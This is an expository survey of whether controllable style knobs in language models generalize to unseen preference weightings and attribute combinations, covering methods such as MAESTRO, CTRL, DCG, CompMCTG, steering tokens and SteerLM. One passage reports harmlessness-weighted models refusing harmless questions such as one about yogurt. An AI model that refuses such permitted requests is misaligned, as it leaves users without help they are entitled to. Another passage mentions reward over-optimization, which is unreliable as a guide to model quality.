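# Whether controllable style knobs generalize to unseen preference combinations

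## How style knobs work and what counts as an unseen setting

A style knob is an input, such as a number, a tag or a phrase, that a user sets to control how a language model answers. Changing the setting might shift the reply to the same question from cautious to thorough. Researchers call a model that takes such a setting along with the prompt a conditioned model. Users can choose any setting, but training covers only a sample of them, so the knob's usefulness depends largely on how the model responds to settings it wasn't trained on.

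Lee, Cho and Park (2026) give an example in *Which Preferences to Train On?* from MAESTRO, a conditioned model they built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its setting is a plain sentence before the question, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." They asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. At 100% helpful, the model listed deer, ducks, elk, moose, bear and others, and recommended hunting as a way to spend time outdoors. At an even split, it gave a similar list and added that the reader should check local laws and get the proper licences. At 100% harmless, it apologized and declined to answer.

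The objectives here are helpfulness and harmlessness, and the percentages form a weighting, which is a set of non-negative numbers, one per objective, that add up to 1. A weighting that puts everything on one objective, such as (1, 0), is a corner weighting. The wording of the knob varies between systems. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses special markers instead of a sentence, one per objective, each followed by its number.

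### Rewards, weightings and the Pareto front

The score for each objective comes from a reward model, a second model that grades answers. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and fit the reward model so that the preferred answer scores higher. The fit usually assumes that the chance a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r is the reward and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, so equal rewards mean even odds (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*). Other graders are simple classifiers. A knob's name can mislead about what its grader rewards. For example, the humour score that Lee and colleagues used comes from a classifier of humorous text, and it favours brief, casual replies over long expository ones.

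Next, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model. This "KL penalty" is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the drift, and a coefficient β sets its strength. Zhou and colleagues describe the penalty as crucial because it preserves variety and guards against over-optimization, in which the reward rises while the text gets worse.

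An update needs one number per answer, whereas two objectives give two. Linear scalarization solves this by multiplying each reward by its weight and adding:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

If harmlessness gets 80% of the weight and helpfulness gets 20%, an answer that scores 1.5 for harmlessness and −0.5 for helpfulness earns 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 1.1. The older method trains a separate model for every weighting, so eleven weightings require eleven training runs and eleven stored models. A conditioned model needs one run. At each step, the training program picks a weighting, writes it into the prompt, and grades the answer with that same weighting. The model's behaviour at a weighting that never came up in training depends on generalization.

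When objectives conflict, no answer is best on all of them. One answer dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of answers that no other answer dominates, so moving along it to improve one objective means doing worse on another. Researchers usually compare sets of answers by their hypervolume. On a plot of two objectives, each answer and a fixed, poor reference point form opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover. It grows when the answers improve and when they spread out.

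### Where the idea came from

Conditioned language models grew out of reinforcement learning for agents with several goals. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) trained a single neural network that takes the weighting of the goals as an input alongside the state of its environment, and tested how it adapted to preferences not seen in training. Their motivating example was a virtual assistant whose style should change with the task, thorough about the weather but brief when giving turn-by-turn directions. During training, they sampled weightings at random and reused the same recorded experience under many of them. Lee and colleagues trace the practice of giving a model the weighting as an input back to work from 2011, and describe the sentence they put in the prompt as the language-model version of it.

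The notion of an unseen combination has a separate source, research on whether neural networks can recombine parts they already know. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a toy language called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands, such as "jump twice" or "walk around left", and each has exactly one correct sequence of actions. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, to translate commands into actions, and varied what they left out of training:

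- They held back a random fifth of the commands. The best network got 99.8% of them right.
- They trained on sequences of up to 22 actions and tested on sequences of 24 to 48. The best result was 20.8%.
- They showed the word "jump" only on its own, while other verbs appeared in every construction, and then tested "jump twice" and its relatives. The best result was 1.2%.

In the same test with "turn left" in place of "jump", the best network reached 90.3% accuracy. Lake and Baroni attribute the gap to the rest of the training data. Many other commands, such as "walk left", include a left turn in their correct answer, so the network had already been trained on that action in combination with others. Adding combined "jump" commands to the training data also helped. With 8 of them, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it rose to 88.4%.

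*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts a follow-up in which Lake, Baroni and a colleague rearranged only familiar words. They found considerably more systematic generalization than before but still concluded that the networks do not learn compositionally. These networks were tiny by present standards, and their scores predict little about a current language model. The more durable finding is that scores depend heavily on which examples are left out of training. One network design scored 99.7% on the random fifth and 0.08% on "jump".

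### Four kinds of novelty

Researchers apply the word "unseen" to at least four different situations.

An in-between weighting falls between weightings used in training. He and colleagues trained on eleven weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and then tested on random weightings outside that list, such as (0.35, 0.65). They call these "unseen preferences" and note that the test covers only interpolation, because training included both corners. When training draws weightings at random from the whole range, as in MAESTRO, almost every test weighting is new but close to some used in training. The important factor is then how densely training covered the nearby range.

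A held-out combination consists of values that appeared in training, but never together. In SCAN, "jump twice" is one such combination. With style knobs, a developer might train a model on formal long answers, formal short answers and casual long answers, then ask it for a casual short one.

An out-of-range setting lies beyond the range used in training. Examples are SCAN's action sequences that were longer than those in training, and a verbosity setting of 5 when training covered only 1 to 4. Unlike most settings, weightings have natural limits, so no valid weighting is out of range once training includes the corners, where one preference gets all the weight. A model trained only between 20% and 80% helpful would still have to extrapolate to reach 100%.

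A new objective is a quality that the training reward never included. Lee and colleagues trained a model to trade off harmlessness against helpfulness, then prompted it to trade off humour against helpfulness by changing only the text in front of the question.

Success with one kind of novelty is weak evidence of success with the others. A model could handle in-between weightings by blending the behaviours on either side, without having learned what the word "helpful" means. Blending does not help with humour if training never rewarded it.

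### What counts as sensible behaviour

Behaviour at an unseen setting is sensible if the outputs keep the same order as the settings and span a wide range, other qualities don't change, and the text remains good.

Order means that turning a knob up never reduces the labeled quality. He and colleagues measure it with Kendall's tau, which is computed over every pair of settings and equals 1 when all pairs are in the right order and −1 when all are reversed. Eleven settings make 55 pairs, so one swapped pair lowers tau from 1 to about 0.96.

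Hypervolume cannot show whether an agent follows its settings, because it ignores which setting produced which result. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compared one game-playing agent that read the weighting with two that had no access to it. An agent without access had the highest hypervolume in two of the three games, by 1.33 to 0.37 in a battle-arena game. The paper proposes a separate rank correlation for each objective, which revealed a fault that an average could hide. In the game Snake, the conditioned agent followed the weight on one objective closely (0.96) but moved the wrong way on another (−0.66).

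Answers at different knob settings can be in the right order and still hardly differ. He and colleagues therefore also check range, which they measure as the average distance between the reward scores at different settings. Some conditioned models fail this check outright, giving only one or two kinds of answer whatever the setting, a fault known as mode collapse.

Researchers pay less attention to whether the other qualities stay stable, and the measures above do not capture this because they cover only the objectives the knob controls. For example, if the humour classifier favours short replies, a user who turns up the humour will probably get less detail as well.

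The quality of the text needs to be judged by something other than the reward model used in training. On the HH-RLHF conversation dataset, Lee and colleagues found that models with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored those refusals well, but a second reward model not used in training gave them lower scores.

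All of this assumes that some answer can satisfy the request. That is always true of a weighting, because some answer is best under it, but users can set a knob to target scores that no answer can achieve.

### When an abrupt switch is correct

How smoothly a knob works depends on the available answers as well as the model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with scores for helpfulness and harmlessness of A (0.9, 0.1), B (0.6, 0.6) and C (0.1, 0.9). Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness. The weighted totals are 0.1 + 0.8w for A, 0.6 for B and 0.9 − 0.8w for C. A has the highest total when w is above 0.625, C when w is below 0.375, and B in between. The last two columns of the table replace B with a weaker compromise that scores (0.45, 0.45).

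| w | A | B | C | Winner | Weaker B | Winner with weaker B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | C | 0.45 | C |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | C | 0.45 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | B | 0.45 | A and C tie |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | A | 0.45 | A |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | A | 0.45 | A |

With the original B, an ideal model gives one of only three replies, however finely the user adjusts the knob. The whole answer changes between 0.6 and 0.7, then stays the same up to 1.0.

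With the weaker B, no weighting selects the compromise. A and C both score 0.5 at w = 0.5, and at every other weighting one of them scores higher. B is still on the Pareto front, because A is less harmless and C is less helpful. The correct behaviour is to jump from C to A at w = 0.5. Skipping B reduces the hypervolume. Measured from (0, 0), the three answers together cover an area of 0.29, while A and C alone cover 0.17.

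The weaker B sits in a dent, below the straight line from A to C. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains that using a weighted sum amounts to sweeping a flat surface across the plot at an angle set by the weights. The surface can rest against a bulge but never against the inside of a dent. Yang and colleagues drew the same situation and defined their agent's target to exclude such points. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) argues that large parts of the front may be out of reach for this reason when developers align language models, and instead uses an evolutionary search that compares the scores without adding them up. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that a weighted sum also cannot enforce a strict priority, such as putting harmlessness above all other goals.

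The effect is easy to produce. In a small game that He and colleagues used, a player can either fish or gather wood. They trained separate agents on weighted sums of the two rewards, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and one task often crowded out the other. This is probably because time spent fishing is time lost for wood, which makes the front almost straight, and on a straight front the best weighted sum nearly always lies at one end.

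Language models can avoid the dent because they sample their answers from a distribution. A fair coin toss between A and C averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the weaker B on both objectives. If a model can mix its behaviours freely, the reachable averages have no dents and a weighted sum misses nothing important, though Lee and colleagues call this an idealization for any single model. Mixing is also little help to a user who wanted a compromise, since each answer is still one of the extremes.

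The penalty for drifting from the starting model smooths the switch further. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The following figures use the weaker B and assume that all three answers start out equally likely. With β = 0.1, the chance of A rises from 38% at w = 0.5 to 68% at w = 0.6, while the chance of B stays at roughly a fifth. With β = 0.01, the chance of A rises from 50% to almost 100% between the same two settings, and the chance of B is close to zero.

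*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows for a class of such problems that the penalized optimum moves continuously with the weight w and covers the whole front of penalized scores. The optimum moves unevenly, so evenly spaced weights produce clumps of similar results with long gaps between them. *SURF* therefore measures the distance travelled along the front as w rises from 0 to 1 and chooses the weights that divide this distance into equal steps.

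Averaging can also hide a switch. The curves in most experiments show mean scores over many prompts, and if each prompt switches at a different setting, the mean changes smoothly even though the answer to each prompt changes abruptly.

An abrupt change at an untrained weighting is therefore poor evidence on its own that a model has failed to generalize. It is more informative to compare the model with one trained separately for that weighting. If the separate model makes the same jump, the rewards and the available answers are the cause. A reversal of order is stronger evidence of a failure. If a model shifts toward harmlessness when the user asks for more helpfulness, at least one of its two answers is not the best available, whatever the shape of the front. To see why, let y be the best answer at weight w and y′ the best at a larger weight w′, and let d be helpfulness minus harmlessness.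 At its own weight, each answer's total is at least as high as the other's. Adding these two inequalities gives (w′ − w)(d(y′) − d(y)) ≥ 0, so d cannot fall as w rises.

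## Attribute combinations left out of training

Some style knobs use labels instead of weightings. The user picks one value for each attribute, such as "sports" for the topic and "short" for the length, and the model should write text that fits both. Success is easier to judge with labels because the evaluator only has to check whether the text is short and about sports. With weightings, the best answer depends on which answers are available, and a small change in the weights can correctly produce a very different answer.

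### How the test works

Researchers train a model on some combinations of attributes, withhold the rest, and then request texts with both the trained and the withheld combinations. Four news topics and three lengths, for example, give twelve combinations to divide between the two groups. Classifiers check attributes such as topic or emotion in each text, and a program can count the words. The generalization gap is the accuracy on trained combinations minus the accuracy on withheld ones.

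Each attribute value has to appear in at least one trained combination. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that the test would otherwise measure how a model handles an unfamiliar value, not an unfamiliar combination.

The accuracy gap between trained and withheld combinations may be large because the withheld ones are harder, so that even a model trained on them would do worse. Researchers can check for this by withholding each combination in turn, or by testing a second system trained on neither group. The gap can also be small because the model barely follows its labels on any combination, so it means little without the accuracy scores themselves.

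### Control codes

A common way to build a knob of this kind is the control code, a label placed in front of each training text. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a 1.63-billion-parameter language model this way on 140 gigabytes of text. Most of their codes name the source of the text, such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews", and a second code can follow the first, so that a review may also carry its star rating. The training itself is ordinary next-word prediction. The model learns the probability of each word given the words before it and the code:

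p(x | c) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

After training, the user types a code and the model continues with the kind of text that followed that code in the data. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a spider and a scream with the code "Horror", and praise for a kitchen tool with the code "Reviews".

Keskar and colleagues also tried mixtures that were not in the training data. They put the code for a Reddit diet forum in front of a translation template, and the model produced alternating English and German lines about losing weight. They put the politics code in front of a French opening and got a French political post. These are two selected examples with no reported success rate, so they show only that such mixtures are possible. Later papers measured how often such mixtures work. Those papers use the name "CTRL" for the general method of fine-tuning a language model on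 text with codes in front.

### A news topic that never came with a length

In *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, Zhang, Glass and He (2022) divided news articles on four topics into three length ranges. They removed the length from every training request for one topic, such as sports. The model still trained on sports articles and on requests for short and long articles on the other three topics. Lake and Baroni similarly included the word "jump" in SCAN's training data only on its own. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with each topic in turn and averaged the results.

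The study compared two models that take requests in plain English, such as "Please generate an AG news report with a sports topic." The first, PrefixLM-NL, is a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned to continue the request with a suitable article. It resembles a control-code model, except that a sentence replaces the code.

The second, FUDGE-NL, combines a language model with a classifier. The language model gives probabilities for the next word, and the classifier estimates the chance that the text so far matches the request. The system multiplies the two numbers to pick the next word. To train the classifier, Zhang and colleagues paired each text with a true request and with a false one, in which they had changed the topic, the length or both.

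The classifier helped when training included every combination. FUDGE-NL got both attributes right in 91.4% of its texts, compared with 61.2% for PrefixLM-NL. On the withheld combinations, FUDGE-NL's accuracy fell 36.6 points to 54.8%, while PrefixLM-NL's fell 1.9 points to 59.3%. FUDGE-NL's writing also got worse. Its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a reference language model, rose from about 12 to 57, while PrefixLM-NL's stayed near 12.

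PrefixLM-NL's score is modest, but it is too high for a model that ignored the requested length. Such a model would be right about a third of the time, because the three length ranges hold equal numbers of articles. FUDGE-NL probably failed because its classifier was never trained on requests that combined the withheld topic with a length. The classifier's estimates affect the choice of every word, so unreliable estimates would damage the writing as well as control over its attributes.

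In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues removed all the articles on one topic from the training data. PrefixLM-NL then wrote on that topic in 22.2% of attempts, compared with 96.7% for the topics it had trained on. The model therefore had far more trouble with a topic it had never seen than with a new combination of attributes it had seen separately.

The result for PrefixLM-NL is also much better than the 1.2% that Lake and Baroni's best network scored on "jump". The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since a SCAN answer has to match exactly. The SCAN networks were trained from scratch, whereas GPT-2 had already been trained on a great deal of web text, including the ordinary English words in the requests.

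### Emotions and dialogue acts

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Seen to Unseen*, tested unseen attribute combinations in conversation. Their model writes a reply with one of six emotions and one of four dialogue acts, such as informing or asking a question. They trained it on 18 of the 24 pairs and withheld the other 6.

With CTRL's control codes, 71.27% of replies had the right emotion on trained pairs and 67.34% on withheld pairs. The share with the right act fell further, from 43.15% to 33.50%. Zeng and colleagues' method, DCG ("disentangled controllable generation"), fell only 0.41 points on emotion, to 70.66%, and 0.11 points on act, to 38.98%. If the withheld pairs had been much harder than the trained ones, DCG should have fallen more, so most of CTRL's drop probably came from CTRL itself.

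DCG did worse than CTRL on trained pairs, where its figures imply an act accuracy of about 39%, four points lower. Control over the act was weak throughout, given that random guessing among four acts would be right 25% of the time.

DCG leaves the underlying language model, DialoGPT, unchanged and trains only a prompt, a series of vectors placed in front of the conversation. To build the prompt, it looks up DialoGPT's own word vectors for the requested values, such as "happiness" and "question", and passes them through one small network. All values share that network, so it has to learn a single transformation that works for all of them. Other prompt methods store a separate set of numbers for each value.

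An additional training term pushes the model to use both values. Let d be the conversation, r the real reply and c its correct pair of values. The term is

L = −log [ P(r | d, c) / (P(r | d, c) + Σ P(r | d, c′)) ]

where each c′ is a false pair with at least one value changed. Suppose the correct pair is happiness and question, and the only false pair is surprise and question. A model that ignores the emotion gives the reply the same probability under both pairs. The fraction is then 1/2 and the term is about 0.69. The term approaches zero only if the reply becomes much less likely when the requested emotion is surprise. When Zeng and colleagues removed this term, emotion accuracy on the withheld pairs dropped by ten points to 60.41%, and act accuracy dropped by about one.

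The false pairs can include pairs with no training replies, so a withheld pair may not be entirely new to DCG at test time. But the term only teaches the model which replies don't belong to such a pair, without giving it an example of a reply that does.

Zeng and colleagues also plotted the prompt vectors for all 24 pairs. With CatPrompt, an earlier method that trains a prompt for each attribute separately and joins them, the 24 points nearly merged into four, one for each act, so the prompts held little information about emotion. With DCG, the pairs stayed separate, and changing the emotion shifted the prompt in the same way for every act.

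### Why control codes overfit to their pairs

Ordinary training with control codes does not require this kind of regularity. To see why, take two emotions and two acts. Let e be 1 for a happy reply and 0 for a neutral one, and let a be 1 for a question and 0 for a statement. Write s for how strongly the model favours ending with a question mark:

s = b + u·e + v·a + k·e·a

Here b is the starting level, u is the effect of the happiness code, v is the effect of the question code, and k is any extra effect when both codes appear together. If training covers only neutral statements, happy statements and neutral questions, those examples determine b, u and v but not k, because the product e·a is zero in all of them.

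If k is 0, the question code works on happy replies just as it does on neutral ones. If k equals −v, the question code does nothing when the reply is happy. Both values of k fit the training data equally well, so more training on the same three pairs won't distinguish them. Which one the system learns depends on factors such as how it represents the codes and what the language model learned before fine-tuning.

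A model is more likely to overfit when one label predicts another. If every training text about books is also positive, the model can produce positive text from the "books" code alone and ignore the sentiment code without doing worse in training. It will then probably write a positive text about books even when asked for a negative one.

Zeng and colleagues compared CTRL with a plainly fine-tuned model. CTRL produced the right act more often on trained pairs but less often on withheld pairs (33.50% against 35.66%). They suggest that adding control codes directly may cause a model to overfit to the combinations it has seen.

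### CompMCTG: choosing what to withhold

How much a model loses depends on which combinations researchers withhold. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, built a benchmark called CompMCTG to study this. It uses four collections of reviews with two to four attributes each, such as sentiment, topic and tense. The smallest collection has 8 possible combinations and the largest has 40. The benchmark divides them in three ways:

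- Hold-Out withholds a single combination. Zhong and colleagues repeat the training until each combination has had its turn, so differences in difficulty cancel out.
- ACD, for "attribute compound divergence", withholds half the combinations and makes the two halves as different as possible.
- Few-Shot trains on the smallest set of combinations that still includes every value.

ACD needs some explanation. Suppose the attributes are sentiment, topic and tense. If researchers divide the combinations at random, a pair such as "positive, past" will usually turn up in both halves, with different topics. The withheld half then contains few new pairs. ACD counts how often each pair of values occurs in each half. If a given pair makes up a share p of all pairs in the trained half and q in the withheld half, the similarity of the halves is

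S = Σ pᵅ q¹⁻ᵅ

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. S equals 1 when the halves contain the same pairs in the same proportions, and 0 when they have no pair in common. A search program swaps combinations between the halves to make 1 − S as large as it can. The choice has a considerable effect. On one collection of restaurant reviews, CTRL lost almost nothing with a random division, but with ACD it lost 5.65% of its accuracy.

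The table gives average accuracy over the four collections, first on trained combinations and then on withheld ones. Accuracy is the share of individual attributes that the generated text expresses correctly.

| Method | Type | Hold-Out | ACD | Few-Shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | trained jointly | 78.9 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 70.0 | 77.9 → 65.9 |
| DCG | trained jointly | 79.7 → 76.7 | 78.4 → 67.7 | 78.9 → 59.3 |
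| Contrastive Prefix | trained jointly | 83.8 → 80.4 | 81.2 → 69.8 | 79.9 → 57.6 |
| Distribution-Lens | trained separately | 84.8 → 55.6 | 85.5 → 49.5 | 87.8 → 51.5 |
| Prior | trained separately | 73.6 → 49.9 | 78.2 → 50.1 | 85.2 → 51.7 |
| FUDGE | guided by classifier | 59.4 → 42.1 | 57.2 → 41.5 | 58.0 → 40.9 |
| PPLM | guided by classifier | 41.1 → 40.6 | 42.3 → 39.6 | 43.1 → 40.2 |
| Llama 2 | five examples in prompt | 62.6 → 40.8 | 63.0 → 42.1 | 62.8 → 43.0 |
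| ChatGPT | five examples in prompt | 56.6 → 49.2 | 57.1 → 49.8 | 56.6 → 49.5 |

Methods that learn each attribute separately and combine the parts afterwards lost the most, even though a part that has never seen a combination can hardly overfit to one. Distribution-Lens, for example, searches its internal space for a region where texts with the first attribute overlap with texts that have the second. If the training data has no negative texts about books, there may be no overlap to find. Methods that train on all the attributes together lost less, but still dropped between 12 and 22 points under Few-Shot.

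PPLM has the smallest gap but is the least useful method in the table. It gets only about 40% of attributes right on any combination, and its text is far less fluent than CTRL's. The Llama 2 and ChatGPT results are from 2023 models that imitated a handful of examples, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

In Few-Shot, some values in a two-attribute collection appear in training with only one value of the other attribute, so a model can often infer the sentiment from the topic alone. If it does the same on the withheld combinations, it will get every topic right and every sentiment wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. Several scores in the last column are close to 50%, although the averages also include collections with more attributes.

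The table also qualifies DCG's earlier success, achieved when Zeng and colleagues trained it on three quarters of the pairs. Under Few-Shot, DCG lost almost 20 points and ended well below CTRL, which lost 12.

### Rehearsing new combinations during training

Zhong and colleagues argue that the failures occur because an overfitted model internally represents a new combination of labels much like a similar one from training. For instance, it may treat "positive, sport, present" much like "positive, sport, past" and produce a sentence about sport in the past tense.

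Their remedy, Meta-MCTG, is a form of meta-learning, in which training rewards a model for how well it does after an update as well as before. Each step uses two batches from the training data. If the first contains "positive, sport, past" and "negative, movie, present", the second might contain "positive, movie, past" and "negative, sport, present". The second batch uses the same values in different combinations. Training then proceeds as follows:

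1. Compute the loss on the first batch and make a trial update to a copy of the model's trainable parameters.
2. Compute the copy's loss on the second batch.
3. Return to the original parameters and update them to reduce both losses together.

In symbols, with θ for the parameters and α for the size of the trial step, the quantity to minimize is

L(θ; first batch) + λ · L(θ − α∇L(θ; first batch); second batch)

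The constant λ sets how much the second batch counts. An update that helps only with the exact combinations in the first batch will do badly on the second, so the method favours updates that also help with other combinations.

Zhong and colleagues applied Meta-MCTG to CTRL, DCG and Contrastive Prefix. Accuracy on withheld combinations rose in 17 of 18 comparisons, but most gains were below one point. The largest was 3.64 points, for CTRL, which still scored about eight points lower on withheld combinations than on trained ones. The method cannot be used in the Few-Shot setting, where the losses are greatest, because the training set is too sparse to supply a second batch of recombined values.

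### A token that means "and"

More recent work has tried to teach combining directly. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, use 15 behaviours that a program can check, including answering in Spanish, using 10 to 50 words, writing in lowercase and answering in a set number of sentences. They leave the language model unchanged and train one new input vector, called a steering token, for each behaviour. They add these tokens to the end of the user's prompt.

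Each behaviour has its own steering token, which is trained in two stages. The model first answers a prompt that includes a written instruction, such as "Answer in Spanish." It then receives the same prompt with the token in place of the instruction, and training adjusts the token until the model's word probabilities match those from the first stage.

In the second stage, Radevski and colleagues freeze the behaviour tokens and train one more, the composition token, which goes between two of them. The target is now the model's response to two written instructions at once. Because the behaviour tokens are frozen, the composition token has to learn something that works across many pairs. A penalty keeps its vector at right angles to the behaviour tokens so that it doesn't become a copy of one.

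The composition token trained on pairs drawn from 11 of the behaviours. The other four were German, title case, 70 to 90 words and three sentences. These four had their own steering tokens from the first stage, but the composition token had never worked with them. On Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that met both requirements was as follows:

| Method | Trained pairs | Pairs with a withheld behaviour |
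|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tokens side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% |
| Ordinary word "and" between them | 82.9% | 66.4% |
| Composition token | 90.9% | 76.9% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| Merged adapters | 81.5% | 44.8% |

Radevski and colleagues made the merged adapters by training a separate small set of extra weights for each behaviour and then averaging them. The merged adapters' steep loss is similar to that of the separately trained methods in CompMCTG.

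The row for written instructions provides a check on difficulty, because that method involved no training on pairs. Its accuracy also drops by 19 points from the first column to the second. Radevski and colleagues note that some of the withheld behaviours are harder to combine. For example, German capitalizes all its nouns, which complicates a request for title case.

The four withheld behaviours are also harder on their own. When given the steering token for a single behaviour, the model succeeded 83.2% of the time on these four and 94.7% on the other 11. If success on each behaviour were independent, a pair with one withheld behaviour would succeed about 0.947 × 0.832 = 79% of the time, and a pair with two would succeed about 69% of the time. The actual rate of 76.9% lies between these figures. This rough estimate suggests that leaving the behaviours out of the composition token's training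 lowered the success rate little or not at all.

Every pair in the second column contains at least one of the four withheld behaviours, so the experiment does not test new pairings of familiar behaviours, as Zeng and colleagues' test did for attribute values. The closest test combines three behaviours, since the composition token was trained only on pairs. When all three were familiar, 83.1% of answers using the token met all the requirements, about the same as with written instructions (83.7%). When the set included a withheld behaviour, the figures were 59.5% with the token and 54.0% with written instructions.

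The variations that Radevski and colleagues tried on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, support the argument about k. They gave the composition token different starting values, with and without the right-angle penalty. Accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% on trained pairs but ranged from 55% to 71% on pairs with a withheld behaviour. In the clearest case, the token started from the vector for the word "and", and the penalty raised accuracy on the withheld group from 55.2% to 70.8% while accuracy on trained pairs stayed at 94.2%, so testing only trained pairs would not have shown the improvement.

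The token's advantage over written instructions depends on the model, which limits the claim that it has learned a general "and". It did slightly worse than instructions on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Using tokens and instructions together was more dependable and beat instructions alone on all seven models in that comparison.

Second, the token did poorly when Radevski and colleagues added a fourth behaviour, answering in JSON, in a test of Qwen3-14B. Accuracy with tokens alone fell from 76.3% for three behaviours to 53.5% for four, while accuracy with written instructions fell from 70.6% to 64.4%. Token order also had a large effect, with a difference of 60 percentage points between the best and worst orders for a typical set of four. A token that had fully learned to combine requirements wouldn't depend so heavily on their order, since "short and in Spanish" means the same as "in Spanish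 and short". This weakens Radevski and colleagues' claim that the step from two behaviours to four is strong evidence of a genuine composition operator.

These behaviours are also easier to define than most aspects of style. A program can count words or detect capital letters, but it can't easily judge whether a reply is warm or formal.

### Which combinations to train on

In CompMCTG, the jointly trained methods did worse on withheld combinations as the number of trained combinations shrank. Training on fewer combinations may also mean training on fewer texts, so the benchmark results alone don't show which matters. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* separates the two factors for image generators and finds that the number of distinct combinations matters more than the number of examples. If the same holds for text, a developer with a fixed budget should cover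 more combinations, even if that means collecting fewer examples of each.

Training on combinations also seems to teach models something that training on single attributes does not. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) asked models to display several language skills at once in a short paragraph on a given topic. Of the 101 skills, which ranged from literary devices to logical reasoning, 48 appeared in the fine-tuning examples only on their own. The other 53 appeared alone, in pairs and in threes.

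The table shows how often a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model earned full marks when it had to combine skills from the set of 48. GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded the model's output.

| Fine-tuning texts | Two skills | Three skills | Four skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 4% | 1% |
| Single skills | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| Single skills and pairs | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| Single skills, pairs and threes | 78% | 37% | 9% |

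Training on single skills raised the model's success rate on one skill at a time from 46% to 87%, but made almost no difference when it had to combine three. Training on pairs of other skills raised the three-skill score fivefold. The amount of text doesn't explain the benefit of richer combinations, because in a separate comparison, 8,000 texts that included about 2,000 with three skills worked better than 10,000 texts with only one or two. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models acquire a "meta-skill" of combining, though no version of the model exceeded 2% when combining five of the set-aside skills.

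Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found a similar benefit with reinforcement learning. They attached up to six checkable requirements to each training prompt, such as a length limit and a list of words to include, and rewarded the model for each one it met. They used a table of conflicts to avoid combining contradictory requirements. They then tested the model on 58 kinds of requirement that were not in the training data. Training with several requirements per prompt gave better results than training with one, and using five or six still helped, although the test prompts contained no more than two.

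In the same experiments, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on limits such as "at most 20 to 40 sentences" and tested it outside that range, on limits from 1 to 20. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the tested range. A model trained on a wider range that included the tested one did as well as the model trained on the tested range, and often better.

This training also made answers worse in other ways. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model improved from 25.5% to 44.6% on the new requirements, but its score on a general test of chat quality fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues use the example of asking for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Many models prioritize the recipe and break the rule, while models with this training tend to follow the rule even if it makes the recipe worse. To balance the two, Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward for general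 answer quality.

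## Asking for a reward level or a direction: SteerLM, RiC and DPA

Labels such as "short" and "sports" put a text into a category. With a finer knob, the user requests a score, such as 6 out of 9 for humour, and the model should write an answer that a grader would score that way. Users can combine scores freely, so they may request combinations that no answer could receive. With another kind of knob, the user sets a direction by saying how much each quality should count, for or against, and leaves the level to the model.

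### SteerLM: writing the scores into the prompt

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, developed a score-based knob at the chip company NVIDIA as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a grader. The starting point is Open Assistant, a set of 48,800 conversations in which people rated each reply. A language model learns to predict seven of the ratings, including quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity, as whole numbers from 0 to 9.
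2. Score existing answers. The grader rates the HH-RLHF conversations, which came without such ratings. It also rates the Open Assistant replies again, which evens out differences between strict and lenient raters.
3. Fine-tune the main model. Each training example consists of a prompt, a line of scores such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9", and the reply that earned those scores.
4. Add new answers. The fine-tuned model answers the training prompts with a requested quality of 9, the grader scores the results, and the model trains on them too.

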